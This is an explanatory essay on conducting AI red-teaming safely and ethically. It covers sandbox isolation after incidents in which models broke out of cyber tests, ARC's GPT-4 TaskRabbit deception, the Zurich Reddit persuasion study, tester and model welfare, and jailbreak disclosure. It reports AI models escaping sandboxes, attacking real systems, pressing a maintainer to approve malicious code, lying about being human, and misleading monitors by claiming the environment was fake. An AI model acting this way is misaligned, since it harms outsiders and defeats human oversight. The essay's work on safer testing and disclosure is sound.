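Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models after the July incidents. It also briefly paused its own cyber tests, along with some higher-risk training. The company told Axios that the training pauses gave it time to set up live monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*). When outside tests resumed, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to practices covering isolation, task design, the wording of instructions and monitoring.

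By default, a cyber test should run in a sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model, and the partner should verify this before every evaluation. These requirements directly address the mistake in Irregular's exercises. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic will work with the partner to find out whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its scope. This addresses the situation at AISI, but it is a weaker safeguard because the model may do harm before anyone stops it.

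To guard against a break-out like OpenAI's, partners should also have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and then try to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. Because this test is itself dangerous, Anthropic wants close human supervision, no internet connection and, ideally, a second sandbox around the first. It also advises testing at length, because an evaluation may involve thousands of runs and a few failed attempts cannot rule out a rare success.

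Partners should confirm that each exercise has a solution, because a model that cannot finish its task inside the sandbox tends to look outside it. The internal research model, for example, searched online for alternatives after it failed to reach its intended target.

The Opus 4.6 incident shows that checking an exercise before it starts is not enough. The model accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to quit because the task was now impossible, but a fault in the test software kept the command from working. It began exploring only after this first failed attempt, and it found the route to the internet. It tried to quit seven more times during the run. The exercise may well have been solvable when it began, so the bank's testers should also check during a run that the target still works, and make sure that the model can stop.

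**The prompt should state the scope as an instruction**, listing the targets and permitted actions. It should use "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". If the network turns out to be open, the instruction still applies, but the claim becomes false and may lead the model to treat everything it finds as fake. None of the prompts in the four incidents specified which systems were in scope.

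The reruns of Opus 4.7 support this requirement. The model had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. With the record unchanged, it continued to engage the company's system in about 69% of reruns. Adding proof that the company was real made almost no difference. A notice on the company's system saying access was not permitted reduced the rate to about 23%, and a message from the operator forbidding access reduced it to zero.

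But instructions can become less effective during a long run. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when researchers inserted a reminder of the scope just before its next action, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. The original run lasted nearly 1,900 actions, so an instruction given once at the beginning may have little effect by the end. The false police tip also suggests that a list of permitted actions is safer than a list of forbidden ones, since nobody can think of everything a model might do.

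Partners should monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic throughout the test. The monitor should be given the test's scope so that it can alert a person and end the exercise if the model goes outside it. Each run in the 2026 incidents involved about 10 to 34 hours of work, which would have left plenty of time for this. Mythos 5 reached the internet at around its 30th action and did not publish the package until around its 1,400th.

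A monitor that reads the model's reasoning can also be misled by it. Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors, which reviews records after the event, on the Mythos 5 run. It flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model kept writing that the environment was simulated and the monitor treated this as true. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. But the monitor caught the internal research model only because that model wrote about the harm it had done, so removing the reasoning would have been a mistake in that case.

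Simple rules can cover part of this gap. If the bank's red team uses an AI agent to attack the payments sandbox, software can end the run whenever the agent contacts an address not on the approved list. This rule applies whatever reasons the agent gives. A model-based monitor is still useful for catching misconduct within the approved addresses, such as deleting another team's files.

Anthropic says that its newer monitors, which block an action before it happens, reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents. But Anthropic is judging its own product, using cases it already knew about when it built the monitors. Testing them on behaviour nobody has seen before will provide better evidence.

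### The safest test has nothing real in it

Simulated tools, like those in Anthropic's August experiment, protect outsiders more completely than any of these controls because the model's commands never reach a real system.

After the cases on live websites, Anthropic dropped some public evaluations, switched others to offline copies and rebuilt others so that their tasks do not reach live sites, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*. It also extended its ban on live internet access to all internal evaluations.

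Simulated tests are safer, but as in the August experiment, their results are weak evidence of what a model can do, and a simulated server may lack a flaw that a real one has. A simulation could show the bank's testers whether their agent would try to pay a fraudster. To learn whether the payment would go through, they need to run the real payments software on sealed machines with play money. A sealed network like this is more realistic than a text simulation, but it is safe only as long as it stays sealed, and Irregular's exercises were supposed to run on roughly this kind of network.

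Simulation can also distort a model's behaviour. Knowing it is being tested can make a model behave better than usual, but in these hacking exercises the models behaved worse, because they believed nothing was real and took that as permission to attack. Anthropic suspects that training contributes to this. Many training tasks use mock websites or other simulations, so a model may learn to assume it is in a simulation whenever it is unsure.

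### Repeating the incidents in simulation

To find out how newer models would behave, Anthropic built simulated versions of the incidents. In one, the model faced a hacking exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope, on an imitation internet run by an automated auditor. The researchers counted a run as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, deceived someone, planted malicious software or broke into an outside system. In another, the model had ordinary programming work that it could finish only by testing or breaking the edge of its sandbox. These were the results for Anthropic's models:

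| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox in programming work |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic emphasises that Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5, and in the hacking exercise the fall from 82% to about 30% is too large to be chance. But both newer models scored slightly worse there than Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company in four separate runs. So the exercise shows that Mythos 5 was unusually reckless, and it gives no sign that the newer models are safer than the ones before it. The programming results are better evidence of progress. (Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to try to leave its sandbox, but by its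 own figures Sonnet 4.6 tried more often.)

The percentages don't predict how often models would behave badly in real use, because the auditor tried to provoke bad behaviour and nobody knows how often a real task is impossible to finish within its scope or leaves the model's authority unclear. In every run with a severely harmful action, the model had concluded, correctly, that something about the situation was fake. In about a quarter of the harmful runs by Mythos 5, the model accepted that the computers were real but decided that the people it met were bots or actors. The auditor's messages may have revealed this, since a language model wrote them. Attacking an obviously fake company is less worrying than attacking a convincing one, and the exercise cannot fully distinguish between the two.

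None of the eight models in the table carried out a simplified copy of the attack on Hugging Face. The model from the August experiment, a version of Opus 4.8 trained on tasks that rewarded cheating, did so in 38% of runs. The exploits were deliberately easy, so the test measured willingness rather than skill.

AISI has also investigated the misconduct in its own tests, and it agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested. The two organizations disagree about why newer models did better. According to XenoSpectrum, the disagreement is over whether the cause was improved training or the models' awareness of being evaluated. If it was awareness, some of the improvement could disappear on a real network, and it would be a serious mistake for a developer to relax containment because of good scores.

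A later Anthropic test, called Siren, gave six models routine tasks instead of impossible hacking exercises. The models worked in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with useful material just outside the permitted area. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 misused this material in 25.8% of scenarios and Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%. The rate was between 0.6% and 1.6% for Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models. Stating the rules explicitly reduced the number of attempts. This is the strongest sign so far that models are improving, but Anthropic again tested its own models, and the rates do not estimate behaviour in everyday use.

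Anthropic gives part of the credit to training tasks that a model cannot complete honestly and that reward it only for accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with early forms of these tasks and one without. Its safety tests showed only a small difference between the two, and employees found the version without the tasks much more usable, so the company released that one. It now calls leaving the tasks out a mistake. In a later comparison, a version trained on more of these tasks averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where 1 is best, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. The company has still not found a single root cause.

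Even a rate of 0.6% would mean about 60 violations in 10,000 scenarios like those in Siren. Anthropic's documentation for agent developers, as Exame describes it, accordingly says that a model's behaviour is not a security control. It advises developers to allow network connections only to the destinations an agent needs, and to review the list of allowed destinations regularly.

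## What is owed to deceived people, to testers and to the models

A sealed network keeps a model away from other people's computers, but to find out whether it can persuade someone to do something, testers have to let it talk to a person. Telling that person the truth may spoil the result. Spending their days inventing or reading abuse may also harm the testers. Some writers think the tests could wrong the models too.

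### The stranger in the GPT-4 test

Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI gave ARC early versions to test whether they could copy themselves and gather money and computing power. ARC connected the model to a program that let it run code and give jobs to copies of itself. ARC also told the model that its goal was to gain power and become hard to shut down. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the model was ineffective at copying itself and gathering resources, though ARC did not fine-tune it or test the final version.

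One task was phishing, or tricking someone into giving away a password. The targets were ARC employees playing a part or people who had agreed to let the model try. But for another task, ARC let the model hire a stranger through TaskRabbit, a website where people pay others to do small jobs.

ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example* gives the transcript. The model needed an account with 2Captcha, a service that solves CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated programs. Opening the account required solving a CAPTCHA. ARC gave the model a TaskRabbit login, a false name and a debit card with $250 on it, and told it to hire a human to open the account. A researcher carried out the model's browsing commands, typed its messages into the chat and told it what appeared on the screen. ARC said the researcher would have taken over if a message seemed likely to upset or frustrate the worker.

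The worker opened the account in about 15 minutes. When the model tried to log in, it encountered another CAPTCHA and planned to pass it to a copy of itself, which could not have solved it either. The researcher replaced this plan with a hint that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. The model went back to the worker, who solved it, but then a second one appeared.

At this point the worker jokingly asked whether he was dealing with a robot. In its written reasoning, the model decided not to reveal that it was one and to make up an excuse. It told him it was not a robot and had a vision impairment. He solved the second puzzle and received a five-star review and a 10% tip. By then the CAPTCHA had expired, and the researcher ended the test rather than press him further.

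OpenAI's published summary ended with the worker supplying the answer. It left out the researcher's hint and the expired puzzle, so the model appeared more independent and successful than it was.

### The charge against ARC and the defence

Critics thought it was wrong to experiment on a person without his knowledge. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, lists the worker among those allegedly harmed. *How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4*, by thinkingaides, argues that a fair researcher would have stopped once the worker had opened the account, because that was the model's task. The transcript partly supports this. Without the hint, the model might never have returned to the worker, and he might never have asked his question. But the hint did not mention lying, and the model wrote the lie without help.

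Defenders replied that a researcher saw every message before the worker did. Like Christiano's comparison with the planned release, this is a reasonable answer to the fear that the model might manipulate someone into helping it escape, but not to the complaint about deception. Unlike the worker, the OpenAI staff and customers already using GPT-4 knew that it was an AI. The supervision also makes ARC more responsible for the lie, because a researcher typed the answer into the chat knowing that it was false.

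The worker had a good reason to ask. Vice's *GPT4 Hired Unwitting TaskRabbit Worker* explains that people often use CAPTCHA-solving services to get software past checks designed to stop it. He might have refused to help if he had known the truth, and paying him for his time did not give him that choice.

### When researchers may deceive people

Trott explains in *Informed consent is central to research ethics* that university review boards normally require researchers to tell participants about a study and obtain their consent. A board may relax this requirement if it judges that the study poses minimal risk, or if researchers cannot realistically do the study without deception. US federal rules define minimal risk by comparison with the risks of ordinary life. Under those rules, researchers should also debrief participants where appropriate, by giving them further information afterwards.

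These rules generally do not bind a private organisation that takes no federal money, but they are still a useful standard for red teams. Before deceiving someone, a team should be able to show that the risk is minimal, that it cannot learn what it needs to without deception, that it will debrief the person, and that someone independent has approved the plan.

ARC's test probably met the first condition, since the worker did a short, harmless, paid job. It did much worse on the second. ARC could have learned whether the model would lie by having an employee play the worker and ask the same question, because the model received only text and could not have distinguished an employee from a stranger. ARC needed a stranger only to find out whether an ordinary person would believe the lie, and one worker could not show how often people would.

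A better design would recruit perhaps 50 workers for a study and tell them that some clients would be AI, but not which ones. The workers would be more suspicious than usual, so the results would be less realistic, but they would all have agreed to the deception and the researchers could explain it afterwards. ARC's transcript ends without anyone telling the worker about the deception, and ARC's account mentions no independent review.

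ARC's testing group, which later became METR, soon adopted stricter methods. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes tests in which supervisors generally intercepted messages to real people and sometimes played the recipients' parts. In a phishing test, the target was a student who had consented, and supervisors redirected the emails to themselves. The agent instead researched a stranger with the same name and used the stranger's details in its draft. The stranger never received the email, but the student's consent could not cover research on someone else. Testers should therefore limit whom the agent may look up, in addition to getting the target's consent.

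Many AI researchers come from computer science, where studies of people are less common. McKee (2023), in *Human Participants in AI Research*, found that about 12% of papers at one recent major AI conference and 6% at another used original data collected from people. Fewer than a quarter of those papers gave details of ethical review, informed consent or payment. Some researchers who left out these details may still have followed good procedures, but readers could not check.

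### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested how persuasive AI could be among people who did not suspect they were talking to it. They used r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with 3.8 million members where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that the researchers' bots posted more than a thousand comments. The bots' false identities included a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

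The researchers also used a language model to guess the gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics of the people they were trying to persuade, based on those people's earlier posts. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* reports that the researchers passed these guesses to the models writing the replies. According to iAfrica, they also falsely told the models in their instructions that the users had given informed consent and agreed to donate their data.

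The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment only after it was over, and the moderators told the members in April 2025. eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users* quotes an email in which the researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments. They said the importance of the subject made the study crucial "even if it meant disobeying the rules". They described the study as low-risk and argued that it could help communities defend themselves against malicious uses of AI.

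The argument about defence resembles the one for red teaming, but a red team has the owner's permission, and neither Reddit nor the moderators had given any. The risk is also harder to call minimal than in ARC's test. Someone who has survived an assault might confide in a person who claims the same experience, or follow the advice of a false trauma counsellor. In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, a statement from a coalition of technology researchers, Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias said there was "no question" that the experiment was unethical.

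The Zurich team's study had an independent review, but it had little effect. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the university's ethics committee had warned that the study would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes. The university said the committee's decisions were not legally binding, while the researchers said the committee had approved their work. For review to provide real protection, a red team must give its reviewers the power to stop a test.

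Other studies suggest that the researchers could have learned much of what they wanted without deceiving strangers. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested persuasion on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions. In the experiments described in Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), participants knew beforehand that they would be talking to AI, yet about one in ten in Canada and Poland changed how they said they would vote. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in experiments with 6,923 people. The AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for charity.

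The Zurich researchers could reply that people behave differently when they know what they are dealing with, and a later experiment partly supports this. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 participants to different chatbots. One chatbot quietly argued against each user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Over eight weeks it shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation shifted them by 0.36, more than ten times as much. Kalla concludes that survey experiments, which assign people to openly persuasive conversations, probably overstate the danger to democracy.

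Covert tests can answer a question that open tests cannot, but researchers can run them on people who have joined a study and know they are using a chatbot. Such a study still hides the chatbot's purpose, so it needs independent review and a debriefing. The Zurich team reported that its AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones, judged by how often members said they had changed their minds. The team then decided not to publish, so the members it had deceived got no properly reviewed result in return.

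### People whom nobody planned to deceive

AISI had not planned an experiment on the software maintainer whom Claude Mythos 5 pressed to approve malicious code, so it could not have asked for his consent. But it had chosen to give the model internet access, and it could have foreseen that the model might contact real people. The table compares the three cases:

| Condition | TaskRabbit worker | Reddit members | Software maintainer |
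|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal risk | Probably met | Doubtful, because of the false survivor and counsellor | Not met, because malicious code could have harmed his users |
| No other way to learn the answer | Not met for whether the model would lie | Mostly not met | Not met, because a staff member could have played the maintainer |
| Debriefing | None in the transcript | Through the moderators, after the experiment | Owed at once, with help to check his software |
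| Independent review | None mentioned | Advice that the researchers could ignore | Needed before AISI opened the network |

The maintainer was in the most danger even though nobody intended to study him. A review that covers only planned deception would miss cases like his, so reviewers should also ask whom an agent could reach if it acted outside its scope.

The bank faces a more ordinary version of this problem if its red team phones the help desk under a false identity. The bank can authorise the call, but that does not mean the person who answers has consented. It could tell all staff once a year that such tests happen, without giving dates, and let a staff representative review the testers' planned stories. A lost password is a fair pretext, but a dying relative or a false promise of a bonus would hurt people for little extra information. The testers should tell the employee soon afterwards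 that the call was a test, and the bank should promise not to punish anyone who is fooled.

### What the work does to testers

Testers can consent to unpleasant work, but their employer still has to keep it from making them ill. To test whether a chatbot will help with child abuse or racist harassment, a tester may have to imagine being the offender, write what that person would write, and read the answer closely enough to judge it. In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) quote a tester who proposed the motto "The more sinister your imagination, the better your work."

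Gillespie and colleagues compare testers with content moderators, who remove violent and abusive posts from social media. Some moderators have developed post-traumatic stress disorder and sued their employers. Testers also risk moral injury, the distress of acting against one's own moral code, because they may have to write, in character, the kind of threats that moderators delete. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) traces testers' particular needs to this repeated role-playing, and argues that employers and sponsors should treat mental health as a workplace safety issue.

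The comparison with moderators is plausible, but it does not show how many testers become ill or which tasks do the most damage. Gillespie and colleagues found little direct research on testers. They cite one study in which red-teamers, moderators and data labellers faced similar psychological difficulties. Their essay reports no new data. All four authors work at Microsoft Research, though they say they used no internal company information.

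To protect testers, employers and organisers have warned them about disturbing material, encouraged breaks, monitored their mood, and let them choose their topics or opt out. Some companies also offer counselling. Nobody had yet established whether such measures work for testers, and Gillespie and colleagues call for rigorous studies to find out. Ren and colleagues asked their interviewees how employers protected their mental health, but interviews with 17 people cannot measure a programme's effect.

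Low use of counselling is poor evidence that nobody needs it. Organisers of the 2023 DEF CON exercise described the event as safe because no one had used the therapists on call. But people may avoid a therapist because of stigma, pressure to meet targets or fear for their jobs. Monitoring testers' health can become surveillance. Employers also have a reason not to monitor closely, because evidence of harm could help a worker sue.

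A company with enough testers could run a trial of limits on exposure to abusive material. It might randomly assign half of them to switch to other work after two hours of such material, keep the rest on the usual schedule, and have an outside clinic compare the two groups' symptoms six months later. To keep individual answers confidential, the clinic would give the employer only group results. Until somebody runs such a trial, companies should offer sensible protections without claiming that these make the work safe.

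Judging by research on moderators, support from other testers may be among the most effective protections, but secrecy can limit it. Zhang and colleagues note that non-disclosure agreements often hide how red teaming works, and such agreements have kept moderators from speaking about their conditions. An agreement can keep the details of an attack secret and still let a tester tell a doctor, a union or a colleague what the work involves.

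### Contract workers and volunteers

Permanent employees have some job security but may find it hard to refuse a task. Gillespie and colleagues describe a shift towards outside suppliers, often in other countries, whose workers have fewer legal protections and less secure jobs. A developer may offer its own staff good counselling that its suppliers' workers cannot use. Crowdworkers and volunteers get only what the organisers choose to provide, and some outside experts receive credits or prestige instead of money.

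The choice of testers influences what a company counts as harm. Engineers may overlook abuse that mainly affects people unlike themselves, so companies want testers from the groups that suffer it. Gillespie and colleagues warn that asking people to draw on their own mistreatment can become exploitative. Fair pay helps, as does giving these testers a say in what to test, so that they do more than supply painful examples.

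If the bank hires its testers through an agency, its contract should require the agency to give them the protections the bank's own staff would get. Testers should be able to refuse a topic without losing pay. The bank should pay them by the hour, because paying for each successful attack would push them towards worse and worse material.

Automation can reduce how much abuse people have to write, but someone still has to check the automated grader for mistakes. Gillespie and colleagues fear that companies will spend less on support once the remaining workers are less visible. A few people reading only the worst thousand results may have a harder job than a large team writing a mix of mild and severe material.

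### Whether a model can be wronged

In *Red Room 101*, Tait imagines a prisoner strapped to a chair. An interrogator shocks him until he describes crimes he does not want to commit, then removes part of his mind. Tait argues that red teaming would resemble this if the model were sentient, meaning able to have experiences that feel good or bad. Testers would keep pushing the model until it did something against its will, and the developer would then alter it for having given in. Tait wants laws against such treatment wherever sentience is even remotely possible, and warns that an AI treated this way might come to hate people.

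Nobody has shown that a language model feels anything. It learned from human writing, which is full of descriptions of pain, so it could produce a convincing plea for mercy without feeling anything. A jailbreak is also only text. It does not change the model's weights, and the model normally starts its next conversation with no memory of the last.

The lack of memory is the weakest part of this reply. A patient who wakes during surgery and later forgets it has still suffered. If a model could suffer, forgetting would shorten the harm but not prevent it. The argument therefore depends on whether models are sentient, which no accepted test can settle.

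However, Tait's proposed standard is too strict. A remote possibility of sentience would also count against much of the ordinary training and use of AI, and stopping safety tests would endanger people, who certainly can suffer. A more reasonable response is to take precautions that are easy to adopt. If 300 abusive conversations would answer a question, testers should not run 30,000 just because computing time is cheap. Running fewer would also leave human testers with less abuse to read.

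Training a model to be malevolent raises a different question, because it changes what the model tends to do and perhaps what it wants. We would blame parents who deliberately raised a cruel child, partly because the child would lose the chance of a better upbringing. Researchers, however, usually fine-tune a copy and leave the original model unchanged. A malicious model might also be content, if it can be content at all. The danger to people is therefore a much clearer reason for restraint than harm to the model, though researchers should take more care when training a model to express constant distress.

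### Honesty towards models under test

Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims argued in 2025 that AI safety and AI welfare are in moderately strong tension. Developers constrain, deceive, watch and alter their models for safety, and doing the same to people would raise serious ethical objections. Long, Sebo and Sims want researchers to examine the conflict and look for methods that serve both aims. They do not conclude that safety work should stop.

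Deception is especially hard for testers to give up, because a test of whether an agent would steal shows little if the agent knows the money is fake. Testers also interfere with what a model has written. In the phishing test that Kinniment and colleagues describe, the model refused ten times, in about 6% of its actions. Supervisors replaced refusals with statements that the model would make a plan, and let it continue. Their aim of measuring what the model could do was legitimate, but replacing the refusals would be hard to defend if they expressed the wishes of a sentient being.

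Lying to models can also harm people. If iAfrica's account is correct, the Zurich team's false statement about consent may have helped the researchers get past objections that would have protected Reddit users. The break-ins during Anthropic's tests also followed a false statement to the models about internet access, though that statement was a mistake.

One partial remedy is to keep certain statements true in every test. A developer could promise never to lie to a model about which systems it may attack or whether a real person is at risk, but still invent other details, such as names and sums of money. Anthropic's requirement that prompts forbid internet access, rather than claim there is none, fits this rule. The developer would still have to stop criminals from imitating its trusted messages, and the model would need a way to recognise the real ones.

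Anthropic says it is uncertain whether its models have welfare, but it has made some commitments about it. In August 2025 it let some Claude models end persistently abusive conversations in its chat products. That November it promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, and to interview models before retiring them. In its principles for Claude, published in January 2026, it says that it cares about being honest with the model but must balance this against the need to test it in artificial scenarios. None of these commitments prevents Anthropic from deceiving a model during a test or training a copy to be malevolent.

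## What to publish, share and destroy after a test

A test can hurt people after it ends, through what the testers publish or fail to delete. Suppose the bank's red team has trained a fraud model and used it to find a way past the payment monitor. The team now holds five kinds of material:

| Material | Who gains from its release | Who could misuse it | Sensible default |
|---|---|---|---|
| The finding that the monitor misses a certain kind of theft | Other banks, customers and regulators | A thief, who learns where to look | Publish in general terms after the repair |
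| The attack, meaning the exact messages that worked | Engineers who must repair the fault and check the repair | Anyone who can copy and paste | Send only to those engineers |
| The training data | Researchers who want to repeat the experiment | Someone who wants to train another fraud model | Share on request, under an agreement |
| The fraud model's weights | Auditors who need a model with a known fault | A thief who lacks the skill to train one | Lock up, then delete |
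| The logs of what the testers and models did | Investigators, if something went wrong | A blackmailer, if the logs hold private data | Remove private data and keep for a set period |

The bank has to consider these materials together, because one can often replace another. Withholding the weights achieves little if the testers publish the training data and code, since anyone with suitable hardware could then retrain the model. Logs usually contain the attack word for word, so a team that cuts the attack from its report but shares the logs has still released it.

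### Telling the owner first

Software testers usually release their findings through coordinated disclosure. They tell the owner privately, allow a set time for repair (the embargo), and then publish. The wait keeps criminals from learning about the flaw while customers are still exposed, and the deadline stops the owner from suppressing the report. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has brokered such arrangements since 1988, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026).

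Embargoes vary in length. In *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, an April 2026 post to a security mailing list, Dahlman (2026) mentioned a maximum of 14 days for flaws reported to such lists. Training a large model takes far longer. Stanley (2026), who handles reports for several large software projects, replied that his limit was 90 days and that the large number of reports was already straining the process.

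The system works best when the owner can repair the flaw, because the attack then loses most of its value. A jailbreak may have no such repair. A filter can block the reported message, but the model may still comply with a reworded one. Google says that fixing these problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" and keeps jailbreaks out of its disclosure programme. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples.

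Each side is partly right. Grok 4.5's uneven results showed that developers can fix known flaws without removing the underlying weakness. If a developer has published a model's weights, even a good fix will not reach copies people have already downloaded.

### One flaw, many companies

A jailbreak may work on several competitors' models, whereas a software flaw often affects only one product. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes two that worked with almost the same wording on different chatbots, one on eight services and the other on seven. CERT/CC told most of the companies on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April. It published on 25 April, so most companies had 50 days to respond and X had 17.

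CERT/CC wrote that companies had changed their services to prevent the jailbreaks, but the only company statement it published came from DeepSeek, which called the problem a traditional jailbreak rather than a flaw in the system's architecture. CERT/CC rated the jailbreaks as low in severity on their own but thought their reach made an attack more likely to matter. Companies that share a flaw also need to agree on a publication date, since one that announces its repair early may alert criminals to try the same attack on its competitors.

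Testers may struggle even to find the right person to tell about a flaw. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents in *FLARE-AI*. Only three accepted anonymous reports. One form had seven fields and another had 53. Eight coordinated with other organisations in some way, but the researchers found little evidence that AI developers shared reports with competitors.

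Contracts can also prevent testers from warning everyone affected. OpenAI and Anthropic both require non-disclosure agreements in their reward programmes for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's agreement forbids participants from disclosing jailbreaks without the company's consent, even after they have been fixed. A tester who reports a jailbreak to one company may therefore not be free to tell another whose model has the same weakness.

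Testers outside these programmes may get no answer. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, the company behind Grok, about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it had produced instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, both report jailbreaks and so would benefit from easier rules, but the contract terms they quote support their complaint.

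Anthropic has since opened a better channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5. Anyone can use it without signing a non-disclosure agreement. They can also tell other affected companies, and can publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic does not pay for these reports, and the channel does not cover biological or chemical weapons, where a leaked jailbreak could do the most harm.

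Longpre and colleagues built a tool, also called FLARE-AI, that lets a tester fill in one form and send it to many developers and coordinators. The form requires only six answers, and the tester chooses who receives the report. If the flaw involves child sexual abuse material, the tool directs the tester to the appropriate authorities and does not transmit the report, because even sending the evidence could be a crime. The tool could make reporting much easier, but developers can still ignore the reports, and the researchers had not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs.

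### When to publish a flaw that nobody has repaired

Secrecy about a flaw has to end at some point, or customers will never learn about the risk. 0DIN's *Public Disclosures*, a page from Mozilla's bounty programme for AI flaws, listed 92 reports as public and 767 as hidden, so outsiders could read about 11% of the reports. Some of the hidden ones may be too recent or dangerous to publish, but customers cannot tell whether that is why they are hidden.

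Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest a sensible compromise. Agreements would keep full prompts and harmful outputs secret, but would let researchers warn governments and other affected developers, and describe their work in general terms after a repair or a set period. The compromise suits flaws that have no patch, because customers can often protect themselves without one. The bank can't retrain the model it rents, but if it knows the model is vulnerable, it can lower the agent's payment limit the same day.

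The length of the embargo should depend on how dangerous the jailbreak is, which can be hard to establish. In June 2026, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and other companies had jailbroken Claude Fable 5 and obtained information useful for cyberattacks. The Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic cut off all public access. Anthropic said it had only verbal evidence of a jailbreak, which might be narrow, while the administration cited a trusted partner.

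CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from a Washington think tank, proposes judging a jailbreak by four things:

- how many kinds of request it works on
- whether it works only in a single exchange, or also in long conversations and tasks carried out by agents
- how dangerous the help is, compared with what people can already get
- how many people could obtain or reproduce it

Testers could use the same questions to set an embargo. They can justify a long one if only their team knows about a universal jailbreak that gives expert help with a weapon. If the exact wording is already on social media, secrecy protects hardly anyone, and customers need a warning at once.

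### Releasing small harmful models

Some researchers who build model organisms make them easy for others to use. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced this misalignment in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters, where earlier work had used 32 billion, and offered their models as a foundation for further research. Africa and Mani published code for reproducing their experiments on 108 misaligned models. Other researchers can then check the results and try new remedies without first designing their own misaligned models.

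A criminal would gain little from a half-billion-parameter model that gives bad advice, since better open models are free to download and retrain. But researchers should also assess what the method could do in a larger model. Turner and colleagues found emergent misalignment across a range of sizes and three families of model, so a model's small size does not by itself make the method safe to publish. A stronger argument for releasing their improved small models is that Betley and colleagues had already published the basic method, so the release probably added little harm. A team with a new way to increase a model's skill at cyberattacks could not make that argument.

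### Tiered access to the toxin study

Companies that make DNA to order use software to flag requests for dangerous genes. Researchers at Microsoft used AI to redesign toxic proteins and produced DNA codes for more than 75,000 variants. WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* reports that the screening software did not consistently catch these variants.

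The team began work in late 2023 and spent ten months working confidentially with outside partners to develop tests and repairs. It published in the journal *Science* in October 2025, after DNA companies had widely adopted the repairs. This was a coordinated disclosure involving many software owners and a usable patch, although the repaired software still missed a small fraction of the variants.

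The researchers published the main finding but restricted the sensitive data and code. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes a tiered system that sorts the material by how dangerous it is, from low-risk summaries to complete software. Scientists apply for access to a nonprofit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), giving their identity, employer and purpose. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and approved users sign agreements that include secrecy terms. The researchers also gave IBBIS an endowment so the arrangement could continue indefinitely.

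Nobody made the redesigned proteins, so it is unclear how many would be toxic. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist who generally approved of the study, told WBHM that laboratory work would be an important check but that treaties on biological weapons might forbid it. An executive at Twist Bioscience, a large DNA supplier, said the company had referred fewer than five orders to the police in ten years. That suggests few people attempt this kind of misuse, though the count cannot include orders the software failed to recognise.

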